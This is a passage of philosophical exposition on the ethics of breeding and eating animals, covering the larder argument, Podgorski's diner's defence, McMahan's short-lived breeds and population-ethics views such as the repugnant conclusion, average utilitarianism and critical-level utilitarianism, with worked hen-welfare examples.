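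Defenders of meat-eating do not need such a duty. In Heikkinen's version of the argument, they need only claim that creating an animal does not wrong her if her existence is not worse than non-existence. The asymmetry supports this permission. If good things fully cancel bad ones, the farmer may breed the mixed hen at +10, provided he has no objectionable reason to prefer her to a happier hen. If good things cancel only 80% of their value, he may breed the contented hen but not the mixed one. He may not breed the miserable hen in either case.

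The permission covers only creating the mixed hen. Once she exists, the farmer has the usual reasons to treat her lameness and let her dustbathe, and his earlier freedom not to breed her does not excuse neglecting her. The asymmetry also makes it harder for him to defend slaughtering her by promising to breed a replacement. If the replacement's happiness is no reason to create her, it is hard to see how it could make up for the good life the first hen loses.

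## Whether the buyer wrongs an animal that would not otherwise exist

Even if it is permissible for a farmer to create an animal with a good life, he usually does so to kill her, and the buyer pays him for it. Salt objected that nobody would accept such an arrangement for human beings.

In *The Sanctity of Life*, Salt argued that once we treat life as a benefit that an animal owes something for, we can excuse any treatment of her. Vivisectors could say that a few hours of agony are a small thing to ask in return for existing. Slave-breeders had always made the same argument. The same reasoning would let parents mistreat their children, who owe them their lives, and let cannibals breed victims to eat, as some people in Peru had reportedly done. Sir Henry Thompson had said that animals, unlike people, do not foresee their deaths. Salt answered by quoting an archaeologist's claim that people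 in some cultures face death with indifference. This is a weak reply, and he could have pointed out that babies do not foresee their deaths either.

To Heikkinen, this objection seems to make the larder argument redundant. Someone who applies the argument to pigs but not to people must show that pigs have a lower moral status, and could then justify eating them on that ground alone. But a person might think that animals have no right to life, that killing them still needs a good justification, and that bringing them into existence provides one. *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter* points out that this position needs a principle connecting how an animal came to exist with whether we may kill her. The principle can't be that we may harm someone if we earlier gave her a greater benefit, because that would let a rescuer rob the woman whose life he saved.

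### A duty to eat meat

The philosopher Nick Zangwill goes further than Stephen did. He argues that we have a duty to eat meat from animals with good lives, because the practice of eating them gives them those lives. Humans and livestock have long depended on each other, he says, and this history creates obligations, as friendship does. In his view, we have no duty to eat wild animals because we have no such history with them. He estimates that at least 5% of meat production is good enough for the animals, and his main example is New Zealand's sheep, which graze outdoors.

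Zangwill imagines a farm animal that can speak for an hour and asks the farmer to spare it. Zangwill would tell the animal that it has benefited from a practice that requires every animal to die early, so escaping would be like evading tax. Salt had already criticized this way of thinking when he objected to Thompson's talk of "accepting" life, since nobody can accept something she had no chance to refuse.

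Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, also objects that if we benefit a sheep by giving her a good life, we presumably harm her by ending it, and that Zangwill does not explain why the benefit should settle the matter. Kappes adds that we could benefit animals without slaughtering them. Farms hold about 40 billion mammals and birds at any one time. If 5% of them have good lives, that is 2 billion animals, and just as many would have good lives if one person in four kept an extra pet. This calculation is crude, but it shows that a duty to benefit domesticated animals need not be a duty to eat them.

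Zangwill could answer that the duty is to continue the practice that benefited these animals' ancestors. If he defines that practice narrowly, as raising and eating well-kept animals, it has been good for them. But if he includes factory farms, it has been terrible for most of them, and by his reasoning we might have a duty to end it. Kappes also complains that Zangwill's conclusion is much weaker than his rhetoric. Zangwill calls vegans "selfish free riders", yet he accepts that other considerations could outweigh the duty.

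Zangwill says the argument does not extend to human beings because rationality gives them special rights. He adds that no group of people owes its existence to cannibals. But Salt was asking about a breeder who creates people to be eaten, so only the appeal to rights answers him.

*The Logic of the Larder* (2019), a chapter of *Duty and the Beast*, argues against any duty to create food animals. It proposes that an outcome can be morally good only if failing to bring it about would be bad for someone. Not breeding a happy sheep is bad for no sheep, so breeding one is not a moral achievement. This principle has trouble with Parfit's example of the woman who does not wait three months to conceive. Her child has a life worth living, so it is hard to say for whom her failure to wait is bad.

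### Podgorski's defence of the diner

Meat-eaters only need to show that eating meat is permissible, not that it is a duty. In *The Diner's Defence*, Podgorski tries to show this while granting almost all of Salt's case. He accepts that pigs have the same moral status as humans, that death is as bad for them as for us, and that buying pork causes more pigs to suffer. He claims only that the harm to these pigs is no reason against buying the pork, as long as their lives are worth living.

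Podgorski starts with two common excuses, neither of which is enough on its own. The first is that diners do not kill the animals themselves, but people who hire a murderer are guilty even though they do not do the killing. The second is that the animals would not otherwise exist. To test this, he imagines a culture in which parents love their first two children and then have more only to abuse them, killing them when they are old enough to fight back. The younger children are glad to be alive and would not exist without the custom, but they plainly have a complaint against their parents.

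Podgorski thinks the two excuses work together. His argument is roughly this:

1. An individual has no harm-based complaint against an act that causes her to exist, if her life is good for her and no other available act would have caused her to exist.
2. Farmers can spare an animal suffering and an early death without preventing her existence.
3. Buyers cannot. They can affect only whether farmers breed her.
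4. So an animal with a life worth living may have a complaint against the farmer but has none against the buyer.

He illustrates this with a pig called Dickey. The farmer decides to breed Dickey's mother, and later decides to keep Dickey in a small cage and slaughter him. Dickey can complain about the cage and the slaughter because the farmer could have avoided them after Dickey was born. The diner makes only one decision, to buy pork, and Dickey would not have existed without it.

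Podgorski then applies the principle to a human being. You are about to buy a chocolate bar when a perfectly reliable oracle tells you that the purchase will lead, through a complicated series of events, to the birth of a boy named Theodore. His family will abuse him and he will die young, but his life will be worth living and he will be glad to be alive. If you don't buy the chocolate, he will never exist. Podgorski thinks it is permissible to buy it. But if Theodore were going to exist anyway, and your purchase would cause him extra abuse, buying it would clearly be wrong.

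A farmer might try the same defence, saying he would never have bred Dickey if he couldn't slaughter him. *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter* describes a landlord who refuses to repair dangerous faults and would rather stop renting than fix them. His tenants would otherwise be homeless, so they are better off renting from him. But he could make the repairs and keep renting to them, and his unwillingness to do so is no excuse. The farmer could likewise keep Dickey alive.

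Dorf (2018), in *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem*, makes a similar point about slavery. People whom slaveholders bred for labour would not have existed without the plan to enslave them, but the slaveholders still had a duty to free them once they were born. Dorf adds that some harms result from how an animal was bred. Hens bred to lay very large numbers of eggs suffer from calcium deficiency and prolapses, and turkeys bred to grow huge suffer from their size even in a sanctuary. Nobody could have given such a turkey a different body, so for harms like these the farmer, like the buyer, can argue that the animal would not otherwise have existed.

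Podgorski therefore agrees with Salt about the slave-breeder, but it is less clear what he should think about the slave-breeder's customers. Suppose plantation owners respond to sugar sales by breeding more slaves, whose lives are barely worth living. Podgorski's reasoning implies that the extra slaves have no harm-based complaint against people who buy the sugar. But buying the sugar seems much worse than buying the chocolate, probably because the money pays for the slavery. Theodore's parents get nothing from the chocolate, and their cruelty doesn't help produce it.

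Podgorski allows that buying meat might be wrong because the buyer becomes complicit in wrongdoing, rewards it or benefits from it. He thinks such reasons are generally weaker than reasons not to cause harm, just as enjoying videos of cruel pranks is less bad than committing the pranks. But a diner pays for the next pig to be raised, which is more like paying for the next prank than watching an old one, and so involves the diner more deeply.

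The defence applies to only some meat. Podgorski thinks hens in battery cages have lives nowhere near worth living. He thinks the defence is strongest for beef, because a typical American beef animal grazes for about seven months, or half its life. He also worries that his argument could make people complacent about factory farming.

### Milk, sows and the duty to stop slaughter

Heikkinen first argues that if we accept the defence, milk is harder to justify than meat. The defence works only when demand creates new animals, and milk sales usually lead farmers to impregnate existing cows again. A cow doesn't owe her existence to this later pregnancy, so she can complain about it and about the customers who pay for it. Vegetarians who give up beef but keep eating cheese would therefore be giving up the less objectionable product.

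Some pork has the same problem, because breeding pigs live for one and a half to two years, long enough for demand to cause extra litters. Dickey's mother might therefore have a complaint against the diner even if Dickey does not.

Someone could reply that insemination harms a cow much less than it would harm a woman. Heikkinen agrees that a woman would suffer worse psychological harm, but doubts that anyone who grants cows equal moral status could find the practice fully permissible. The reply has some force, because equal status requires only that equal harms count equally, and the same act can harm a cow less than a woman. A cow's stronger complaint may be that farmers repeatedly make her pregnant and take her calves away.

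Another reply is that if people stopped buying milk, farmers would send the cows to slaughter, so milk drinkers are keeping them alive. Heikkinen answers that these cows would then have a complaint against people who buy beef, since demand for beef would help cause the deaths of animals that already exist. The reply also assumes that we have a duty to protect farm animals. If we do, it is hard to see why that duty would require us to buy milk, which is convenient for us, but never to block a lorry taking animals to slaughter.

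This leads to Heikkinen's second implication. If pigs have the same status as humans, and we must save humans from being killed when we can, we must also try to save pigs. A diner could permissibly buy a sausage roll and still have a duty to vote for a ban on slaughter the same day. Stricter duties of rescue might require her to enter the slaughterhouse by force.

Podgorski can accept this without contradiction. Someone who buys the chocolate ought to call the police when Theodore's parents start to beat him. But accepting it makes his defence much less useful to people who want to keep eating meat, because farmers would have little reason to breed more pigs if the ban passed.

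### Two climate policies and two steaks

The next objection is to the principle behind the defence. Heikkinen imagines a choice between two climate policies. Policy A cuts emissions drastically at a modest cost to people now alive. Policy B largely continues business as usual, which is better for people now alive but leaves every generation born more than fifty years from now enormously worse off, though their lives are still worth living. Choosing B seems wrong. But the two policies would lead people to take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children, so the people who live with the damage from B would never have existed under A.

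This is the non-identity problem, and it makes the following three claims inconsistent:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would have been.
2. Creating someone with a life worth living does not make them worse off than if they had never existed.
3. Choosing policy B is wrong.

The diner's defence seems to rely on the first two claims, so its supporters have to give up the third. Podgorski is willing to, and sides with the philosopher David Boonin, who argues that a woman like the one in Parfit's example does nothing wrong if she conceives without waiting. Heikkinen thinks this is unacceptable, because it also undermines our reasons to leave later generations clean air or working democratic institutions.

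Podgorski considers the same problem for a buyer choosing between two steaks. One comes from a farm where cattle have barely good lives, and the other from a farm where their lives are much better. Whichever steak the buyer chooses, the cattle bred as a result have no complaint. Podgorski thinks either purchase is permissible, and gives three reasons for treating this choice differently from the choice between two children.

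Podgorski's first reason is that buying one steak does not stop the buyer from buying the other, so the buyer is deciding twice whether to create a cow. Heikkinen replies that money spent on one steak can't be spent on anything else, so buyers always choose between whole baskets of goods. Podgorski also notes that parents intend to create a child, while buyers merely foresee that they will create a cow. But the people who choose policy B don't intend to create anyone either, so this distinction would excuse them too.

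Podgorski imagines a shelf of snacks, each with a file describing the child who will be born if you buy it. He thinks it is wrong to choose a child with a miserable life, but not clearly wrong to choose one with a decent life when better lives are on offer. The second judgement is hard to accept if the snacks taste and cost the same, but easier if the better file comes with a snack you dislike.

Podgorski could give a better answer by saying that choosing policy B is wrong even though it wrongs nobody, because when about the same number of people will exist either way, we should prefer those who will be better off. This gives up the first claim but keeps the diner's defence, which concerns only harm-based complaints. It would require shoppers to buy the better steak, at least when the extra cost is small. Podgorski says that readers who disagree with him about the steaks should eat only the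 most humane meat available.

Heikkinen thinks even this version makes buying meat wrong, since a shopper could instead pay a sanctuary to raise a happier animal. But if we count every possible use of the money, it would also be wrong for a couple to have an ordinary child when they could pay for a happier couple to have one. The rule is believable only for alternatives that serve roughly the same purpose. So the climate case is a serious problem for Podgorski's own position, but it does not show that buying beef from well-kept cattle instead of lentils is wrong.

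### Farms with no farmers

Podgorski's defence lets diners blame farmers for what is wrong with farming. Heikkinen suspects that this makes the argument seem better than it is, and tests the suspicion by imagining a future without farmers. You order a chicken with one click, and a machine prints a fertilized egg without using any existing hens. The bird grows so fast that it suffers from health problems, but its life is marginally worth living. After a few weeks its heart fails, because its designers made it just strong enough to last until the bird reached the right size. Robots collect the body. No one could have given that same chicken a better life.

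Podgorski's argument implies that nobody has done anything wrong. Heikkinen expects readers to be troubled anyway, and says we should be suspicious of an argument that depends so much on an accident of how we produce meat. This reaction is not very strong evidence against the argument, because readers may doubt that such a life is worth living, or may object that the designers could have made a healthier breed. If healthier chickens were impossible, the case would be less disturbing, though it might still seem wrong to create an animal solely for meat.

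It is harder to explain away a case in which we breed children who have painful diseases and all die naturally at seven, but are otherwise like other children. They live in something like a kindergarten, their carers treat them as well as possible, and their lives are worth living. When they die, surgeons use their kidneys to save other people's lives. No one kills the children or could have given them longer lives, so by Podgorski's reasoning, neither the carers nor the patients wrong them. If such farms were cheap, we might even have a duty to build them, because patients who die for lack of a kidney would have a complaint against us and the children would not.

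Heikkinen finds this absurd and considers several explanations for why the chocolate seems permissible and the kidney farm does not. Heikkinen prefers the explanation that we are wrong about the chocolate. Many people already buy second-hand clothes or take trains to protect the climate, so asking them to give up a snack because of its remote effects may not be as demanding as it seems. Perhaps we should avoid helping to create Theodore when doing so requires little sacrifice.

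Alternatively, the difference may be that Theodore's birth is a side effect of buying chocolate, whereas the children are created as a means to get kidneys. If that matters so much for the children, and animals have equal status, it must also count heavily against farming animals for meat. A defender of meat-eating could answer that it is wrong to use humans, but not animals, as mere means. Heikkinen replies that this abandons the assumption of equal status that made Podgorski's argument interesting, and brings back the old problem of explaining why humans with very limited mental capacities have protections that cleverer animals lack.

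Podgorski could also say that the kidney farm is wrong even though it doesn't harm the children. This fits his official claim, which is only about harm. But if farming the children is a grave wrong and none of them has a harm-based complaint, he can no longer assume that other objections to buying meat are weak. The kidney farm is therefore a stronger objection to his reassuring conclusion than to his argument.

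### Animals designed to die on time

McMahan imagines a similar case in his 2008 paper on benign carnivorism. A society keeps its population constant but allows some extra births, on condition that doctors painlessly kill these people at fifty and give their organs to younger patients. The extra people have good lives they would not otherwise have had, but killing them is clearly wrong because persons have a right not to be killed.

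He doubts that animals have the same right. Most people, including most ethical vegetarians, think it would be permissible to kill one chimpanzee if its organs would save two five-year-old children, but not to kill one child to save two others. So he weighs interests instead. As in his later work, he doubts that even the combined extra pleasure twenty diners get from eating meat could outweigh the good years the animal loses.

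A farmer might reply that he can't be expected to feed the animals until they die of old age, and that a painless death is kinder than releasing them into the wild. McMahan answers that someone who creates a dependent animal for his own purposes takes on a duty to care for it.

The farmer might also argue that we should judge the practice as a whole, since breeding and killing together are good for the animals. McMahan compares this to nuclear deterrence. A country might be justified in threatening to destroy an enemy if the threat will probably prevent an attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, carrying out the threat serves no purpose and cannot be permissible. We have to judge each act by the reasons that apply when someone performs it, so the good the farmer once did the animal no longer matters at the moment of slaughter.

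McMahan imagines a case in which creating an animal and ending its life are a single act. A breed is genetically programmed to die in good health at the age when its meat tastes best. Farmers would raise the animals in comfort and collect their bodies. No animal would lose any years, because none could have lived longer. He finds it hard to see what could be wrong with this.

He hesitates because of the human version, in which we create people programmed to die at fifty with healthy organs. This seems wrong, but he can't find a satisfying reason. It doesn't seem to violate their rights, since we would not forbid a couple to have a child even if any child of theirs would inherit a defect that would kill it by fifty. Creating people with shorter lives may be unfair, but he doesn't think this is objectionable enough to explain the reaction. We wouldn't necessarily be using them either, because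 surgeons could take organs only from those who freely agreed. If an unknown reason makes the human practice wrong, it may apply to the animals as well.

McMahan notices that we may view a gene that causes early death differently in people and in animals. If some people naturally carried a gene that killed them at fifty, most of us would support efforts to eliminate it. If we found a similar gene in an animal species, we might welcome it because it would provide meat without killing, and feel no more need to remove it than to make short-lived species live as long as others. He is unsure whether to trust this reaction.

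In response to this discussion, Tatjana Višak takes McMahan to believe that designing the animals' deaths would be as wrong as killing them, though he put it less firmly. She explains why that belief is hard to justify. It would require a plausible theory of population ethics, which nobody has yet specified, and an account of welfare that determines when belonging to a shorter-lived breed makes an animal worse off. Such an account is hard to give because we don't usually think a mouse is unfortunate for not living as long as a tortoise.

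### The same life with a different ending

Imagine three pigs with the same lifetime welfare. Each has two good years and dies painlessly in its sleep, though an ordinary pig can live for about fifteen years.

| Why the pig dies at two | Could she have lived longer? | What the farmer could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer kills her | Yes, about thirteen more years | Kept her alive |
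| She belongs to a naturally short-lived strain | No | Bred a longer-lived pig |
| Breeders designed her strain to die at two | No | Bred a longer-lived pig |

If what matters is how good the resulting lives are, the three cases are equally good, provided that the farmer replaces each pig in the same way. On a person-affecting view, only the pig he kills has a complaint, because only she loses thirteen years. This seems a real moral difference, although the three lives contain exactly the same experiences. The farmer could let the pig he kills go on living, whereas no pig exists yet when he chooses a breed.

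The two short-lived strains are harder to distinguish morally. In both cases, the farmer knowingly creates a pig that will live two years when he could have created one that would live fifteen. If that is wrong, it is wrong whether the gene came from a laboratory or a chance mutation. The designers' motives might still count against them, but these don't affect the pig's life.

How the designers work could matter more. McMahan assumes the short-lived animals are different individuals from those who would otherwise have existed. If the designers instead edited an embryo that was about to become an ordinary pig, the result might well be the same pig with thirteen years taken away, which would be much closer to giving her a slow poison. McMahan also assumes there is no antidote to the programming. If one existed, the farmer would have to explain why he didn't give it to her.

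If a pig is designed to die without being slaughtered, the objection that the buyer pays someone to kill an animal who could have lived no longer applies. But if she could have bought pork from a longer-lived and happier breed at little extra cost, she has still helped to create a worse life instead of a better one. Shoppers already face a similar choice between fast-growing and slower-growing chickens.

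## Many barely good lives against fewer better ones

If two breeds of pig yield the same amount of meat, shoppers can simply buy the breed that lives better. The decision is harder when better lives mean fewer animals. A farmer with one barn might keep 100 hens in great comfort, or 1,000 hens whose lives are only just worth living. On the total view, he should add up the welfare in each flock, so the larger flock can be the better choice even though every hen in it is worse off than any hen in the smaller one.

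Derek Parfit observed that, however many people have excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if all its members had lives barely worth living. He called this the *repugnant conclusion*. He compared ten billion very happy people with a far larger population living on "muzak and potatoes", with few pains and just enough simple pleasure to outweigh them.

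### From a hundred hens to ten million

People who don't hold the total view can reach the same conclusion through steps that each look harmless. Suppose a farm has 100 hens, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, for a total of 1,000.

1. The farmer adds 900 hens with a welfare of 1, in a separate barn, so the first 100 notice nothing. The total rises to 1,900. The premise is that adding lives worth living, without making anyone else worse off, leaves an outcome at least as good as before.
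2. He rearranges the farm so that all 1,000 hens have a welfare of 2. The total rises to 2,000. The premise is that when the same individuals exist either way, it is better for them to have more welfare in total and to share it equally.
3. The 1,000 hens at 2 are therefore better than the original 100 hens at 10. The premise is that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

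The farmer can then repeat the process. Adding 9,000 hens with a welfare of 0.2 brings total welfare to 3,800, and then giving all 10,000 hens a welfare of 0.4 brings it to 4,000. Each round multiplies the number of hens by ten, divides their individual welfare by five and doubles total welfare.

| Rounds | Hens | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
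| 2 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.08 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 10,000,000 | 0.0032 | 32,000 |

People who accept the procreation asymmetry may reject the first premise on the grounds that the flocks of 100 and 1,000 are incomparable, so adding the extra hens makes things neither worse nor at least as good. The second premise requires the original hens to lose 8 units each, or 800 in total, so that 900 others can gain one unit each. Someone might doubt that many small gains can justify such large losses, though the losers started out ten times better off than the others. Few people want to give up the third premise. Without it, a farmer could prefer each flock in the table to the one before and still prefer the first to the last.

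Lives with the same net welfare can also contain different amounts of suffering. A hen with a welfare of 2 might have two units of mild pleasure and no pain, like the people in Parfit's drab world, or she might have 60 units of good and 58 of suffering. On the total view, a thousand hens of either kind are equally valuable, although the second flock contains 58,000 units of suffering and the first contains none. Some of people's repugnance at crowded farms may be a reaction to this suffering, which Parfit's example mostly leaves out.

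### An argument for more factory farms

In 2026, Vera Flocke applied Parfit's reasoning to animal charities. Many of their supporters think they should choose whichever way of helping animals produces the most net welfare. Flocke argues that this goal would require us to build more intensive farms, of whatever kind gives animals lives slightly above the neutral level. She doesn't recommend building them. When a reader compared her argument to the larder argument, she replied that she was trying to expose a troubling implication of maximizing welfare.

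Another reader objected that the argument depends on a big "if", because animals on intensive farms may have lives below the neutral level. Flocke answered that she needs only the possibility of an intensive farm whose animals are above that level. Anyone who wants to maximize welfare could then find out which conditions achieve this and build farms of that kind. She pointed out that if you ought to plant an apple tree, you ought to plant a tree, even if there are other trees you shouldn't plant. The reader accepted the logic but thought that saying "we ought to build more" intensive farms sounds like recommending such farms in general. Flocke agreed that her abstract could have made the difference clearer.

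However, the possibility of a slightly positive life is not enough to show that barely good lives would maximize welfare. Suppose a barn's hens get worse off as the farmer adds more of them, so that with n hens in the barn:

welfare of each hen = 10 − n/1,000

With 9,000 hens, each has a welfare of 1, for a total of 9,000. With 5,000 hens, each has a welfare of 5, for a total of 25,000, the most this barn can produce. On these assumptions, 5,000 hens is better than 9,000 on the total view. A third reader suggested that even if intensive farms are better than whatever would replace them now, people a century from now might be able to create a world with more animals than today, most of them living genuinely good lives.

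Flocke's argument is stronger when there are few options. If a campaigner can only close the barn of 9,000 hens or leave it open, and nothing would replace the welfare lost by closing it, the total view implies that she should leave it open. Many donors to animal charities would be unhappy with that result even if they were certain that each hen had a welfare of 1.

Flocke thinks the neutral level matters less than the argument about it suggests. She says that a world with a few blissful chickens is clearly better than one with many miserable chickens, even if the miserable ones are above the neutral level. One of her critics replied that the difference between just below neutral and just above it may be small, but it still separates the lives worth creating from the rest. Flocke's comparison also depends heavily on the word "miserable", which suits a hen with 60 units of good and 58 of bad,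 who suffers a great deal, but hardly suits one who has a quiet life with a little pleasure and no pain.

### Why the usual comforts fail for animals

Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, two philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion, both argue that it would not require us to fill the Earth with people leading dreary lives. Huemer argues that doubling the human population might more than halve average welfare, which would lower the total. The best population would probably be large but still fairly well off. More people also means more inventors and artists, so average welfare might not fall at all. He concludes that the total view doesn't imply that we should pursue "the world of cramped apartments and daily gruel".

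Tännsjö points out that Parfit's larger population is imaginary. If its members' lives are a hundredth as good as those of ten billion happy people, there must be more than a trillion of them to produce a larger total, and the Earth probably couldn't support so many. Governments would also have to control people's reproduction for generations, which would be oppressive and could cause enough misery to cancel out the gain.

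The philosopher Gary O'Brien argued in 2024 that these reassurances no longer hold once we include other animals. Farmers already keep enormous numbers of animals. He cites estimates that they raised between 51 and 167 billion fish in 2017, and between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans. They also decide when most of their animals breed, and few people think that doing this to prawns violates their autonomy. Most of these animals may have bad lives, but farmers raise them to produce cheap food, and someone who aimed at welfare instead could give them much better lives.

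O'Brien mainly argues that species differ in how efficiently they turn resources into welfare. A person eats about 1.8 kg of food a day and a mouse about 3 g, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. Even if the person enjoys a meal a hundred times as much as a mouse does, giving the food to mice produces six times as much pleasure.

He then extends this from meals to whole lives. Rethink Priorities has estimated the *welfare ranges* of several species, meaning the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel at a given moment. It estimates that pigs have slightly over half the human range and chickens a third. It did not study mice, so O'Brien assumes that their range is a quarter of ours. A mouse also lives about two years, compared with eighty for a person, so a very happy mouse's lifetime welfare would be about 1/4 × 1/40 = 1/160 of a very happy person's. But over eighty years,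 one person's food could support forty generations of 600 mice, or 24,000 lives, whose total welfare would equal that of 150 very happy people.

These figures are rough, and some of them favor the mice. Human food contains much more water than the dry pellets laboratory mice eat, so comparing calories instead of weight would reduce the 600 to roughly 200, and the 150 people to 50. A wide welfare range means only that a mouse's moments could be very good, and a caged mouse might spend most of her time near neutral. Housing and cleaning add to the cost. Mice also might not do well in crowds, in which case O'Brien would look for another species that does. Still, people would be the more efficient species only if the figures were very far off, or if human welfare includes something that mice lack.

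John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were higher than others, and Parfit wrote about "the best things in life", such as great music. If these contribute vastly more to welfare than food and play do, people may be the species that produces welfare most efficiently. O'Brien thinks this leads to another unattractive world, where we replace forests with cities full of people listening to Mozart. Whether the planet is full of mice or people, almost every other species disappears, because each one uses resources that the most efficient species could turn into more welfare.

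A consistent supporter of the total view would not necessarily side with Leslie Stephen, even if every pig had an excellent life. If small animals produce the most welfare from the available resources, a cow takes grass and space that could support thousands of them. If people do, raising cattle wastes land that could grow crops for more people.

### Happy ants

O'Brien chose mice because nobody reasonably doubts that they can feel pleasure. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, considers insects, which are smaller and far more numerous. He starts with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, since everyone is nearly as happy and there is nearly twice as much pleasure. Four million with 999,998 each seem better still. After enough steps, the population that seems best is an enormous one in which each person has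 a single unit. By the same reasoning, a large enough population of ants could seem better than the original million people, if ants can have good lives.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this conclusion in theory. They could avoid it by denying that pleasure is all that matters, that the best world is the one with the most total welfare, or that we must always produce the best world, but he finds these options less attractive. He also thinks we should expect the right answer to seem wrong, because we favour our own species and cannot really imagine the difference between a billion and a trillion.

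Sebo doubts that, in practice, utilitarians have to start breeding ants soon. Many insects have huge numbers of young, most of which die early, so it would be much easier to create more insects than to give them good lives. Helping people now may also do more for insects eventually, because how humanity fares will probably determine how many animals of all kinds can flourish in the distant future. O'Brien answers the first point by suggesting small mammals in captivity, whose keepers could control how many young they have. Sebo admits that the second point only postpones the conclusion.

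Doubts about whether insects feel anything may not help much either. If we multiply an animal's welfare by the chance that it is sentient, a trillion creatures with one chance in a million of feeling pleasure count for as much as a million that certainly feel it. Sebo worries that this could make microbes more important than insects. He calls the problem "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle in which a mugger promises ever larger rewards until paying him seems worthwhile despite the tiny chance that he is telling the truth. We could resist this by sometimes ignoring very small probabilities, but it is hard to say how small they have to be.

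### What else could the land support?

Matheny and Chan made a similar point about resources against the larder argument almost twenty years before O'Brien. The larder argument compares buying meat with a world in which nobody breeds the animal. But the land, feed and money that go into raising her could support many more animals if put to other uses.

Some of their figures concern animals that already live on the land. According to *The Case for Reducing Wild-Animal Suffering*, they estimated that wild mammals are 2.25 times as dense as wild birds. The same work lists 1,250 birds per square kilometre of tropical rainforest and 450 per square kilometre of grassland. Combining these figures gives:

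| One square kilometre | Birds | Mammals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical rainforest | 1,250 | 2,812 | about 4,060 |
| Grassland | 450 | 1,012 | about 1,460 |

Suppose a rancher clears a square kilometre of rainforest and keeps one cow on each hectare. He adds 100 cattle, but even if his pasture has as much wildlife as natural grassland, about 2,600 wild birds and mammals disappear. Each cow would have to enjoy 26 times as much welfare as the average wild animal to make up for this. (The sum assumes that the wild animals have good lives, and many people doubt that.)

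The result is different for chicken, because it takes less land to produce. If we count only birds and mammals, buying chicken increases the number of animals. Matheny and Chan argue that it reduces the total once we also count reptiles and other cold-blooded animals, which are far more numerous. And if chickens' lives were below the neutral level, adding more of them would not be a reason to buy chicken.

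Their argument works well against someone who says that we should eat meat in order to create happy animals, since buying beef would be an odd way to pursue that aim. It works less well as an argument for abstaining, because a defender of free-range beef can fairly compare buying steak with what a vegetarian actually does with the money she saves. If she spends it on a new phone, she creates no happy animals. The argument also doesn't apply to meat-eaters like Podgorski, who claim only that buying meat is permissible, not that it is the best use of money.

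### Going by the average

The simplest way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to rank outcomes by average welfare. Adding 900 hens with welfare 1 to 100 hens with welfare 10 reduces the average from 10 to 1.9, so the first step of the derivation fails on this view.

It also rules out too much. If the farmer adds a hen with a welfare of 9 to the original flock, the average falls slightly, so the view implies that her wonderful life makes things worse. If every hen in a flock has a welfare of −60, adding hens at −50 raises the average, so the view implies that adding them makes things better. It can even imply that adding a tormented hen is better than adding happy ones. One extra hen at −50 lowers the original average from 10 to about 9.4, a much smaller fall than adding 900 hens with lives worth living would cause.

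Another difficulty is deciding which animals to include. If we average over a single farm, the farmer can change the answer by selling half of it. If we average over the whole world, and insects have any welfare at all, they outnumber everyone else so heavily that the average is mostly theirs. Suppose there are quadrillions of ants and the world average is 0.001. A new hen then raises the average roughly in proportion to how far she is above 0.001, so we can compare the first and last flocks in the derivation:

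- 100 hens at 10 contribute 100 × (10 − 0.001), or about 1,000.
- 10,000,000 hens at 0.0032 contribute 10,000,000 × (0.0032 − 0.001) = 22,000.

When we count the ants, the average view favours the ten million barely happy hens. It rules them out, as it was meant to, only if we exclude the ants from the calculation.

### A threshold above neutral

The *critical-level view* sets a threshold above the neutral level and counts only how far each life exceeds it or falls short. If the threshold is c, a life with welfare w adds w − c to the value of an outcome. With a threshold of 5, the original flock is worth 100 × (10 − 5) = 500, while the thousand hens at 2 are worth 1,000 × (2 − 5) = −3,000. No number of barely good lives can be better than a happy flock, because each of them counts as a loss.

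That is also the view's main drawback. A hen with a welfare of 1 has a life that is good for her and may harm no one else, yet on this view she makes the world worse by 4. Fourteen such hens make it worse by 56, while one hen in agony at −50 makes it worse by 55. Creating the hen in agony is then better than creating fourteen hens whose lives are worth living. This is the sadistic conclusion, which is also a problem for McMahan's idea of discounting the good in a new life.

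Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, raises a problem that appears only when a population includes several species. Supporters of critical-level utilitarianism have to decide whether one threshold applies to all species or each has its own.

Suppose the threshold is 5 for all animals, and that no mouse can have a lifetime welfare above 1 because mice live so briefly. Even the happiest possible mouse would then count as a loss of 4. Every mouse would make the world worse, however much she enjoyed her life, and it would have been better if mice had never evolved. If the threshold were 0.5 instead, the happiest mouse would count as a gain. But so would a human life at 0.6, and enough of those lives would outweigh any number of excellent ones, which is very close to the conclusion the threshold was meant to avoid.

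Giving mice a threshold of 0.5 and people a threshold of 5 seems to solve both problems, but if a person and a mouse each had a lifetime welfare of 1, the mouse would improve the world by 0.5 and the person would make it worse by 4. It is hard to explain why the same welfare should be worth creating in one species and not in the other. *Multi-species Population Ethics with Critical Levels* considers whether it is better for a human being to exist than for an animal with the same welfare, and treats this as an important question for animal ethics. A lower threshold for mice implies that the mouse's existence is better, which is probably the opposite of what most people who want separate thresholds intend.

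Even with separate thresholds, enough happy mice would also be better than a large population of very happy people. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100, which is 95 above their threshold, are worth 10 billion × 95 = 950 billion. If each happy mouse adds 0.5, more than 1.9 trillion of them would be better.

Farm animals raise a further puzzle about what sets a species' threshold. If it depends on how good a life members of the species can have, breeders could lower it by producing animals that can't live as well. A lame, fast-growing chicken might then meet the threshold even though she would have fallen below the one for her ancestors. We could tie the threshold to the wild species instead, but then a chicken's value would depend on how well jungle fowl live, which seems to have nothing to do with her.

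Some philosophers replace the threshold with a range. A life between, say, 0 and 5 would make an outcome neither better nor worse, and only lives above 5 would improve it. The happy mouse then no longer counts as a loss, but if no mouse's life can get above 1, no number of happy mice could improve the world. Williamson argues that some versions of the range view face the same dilemma between one standard and many, and that setting a threshold for each individual doesn't work either.

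### Accepting the conclusion

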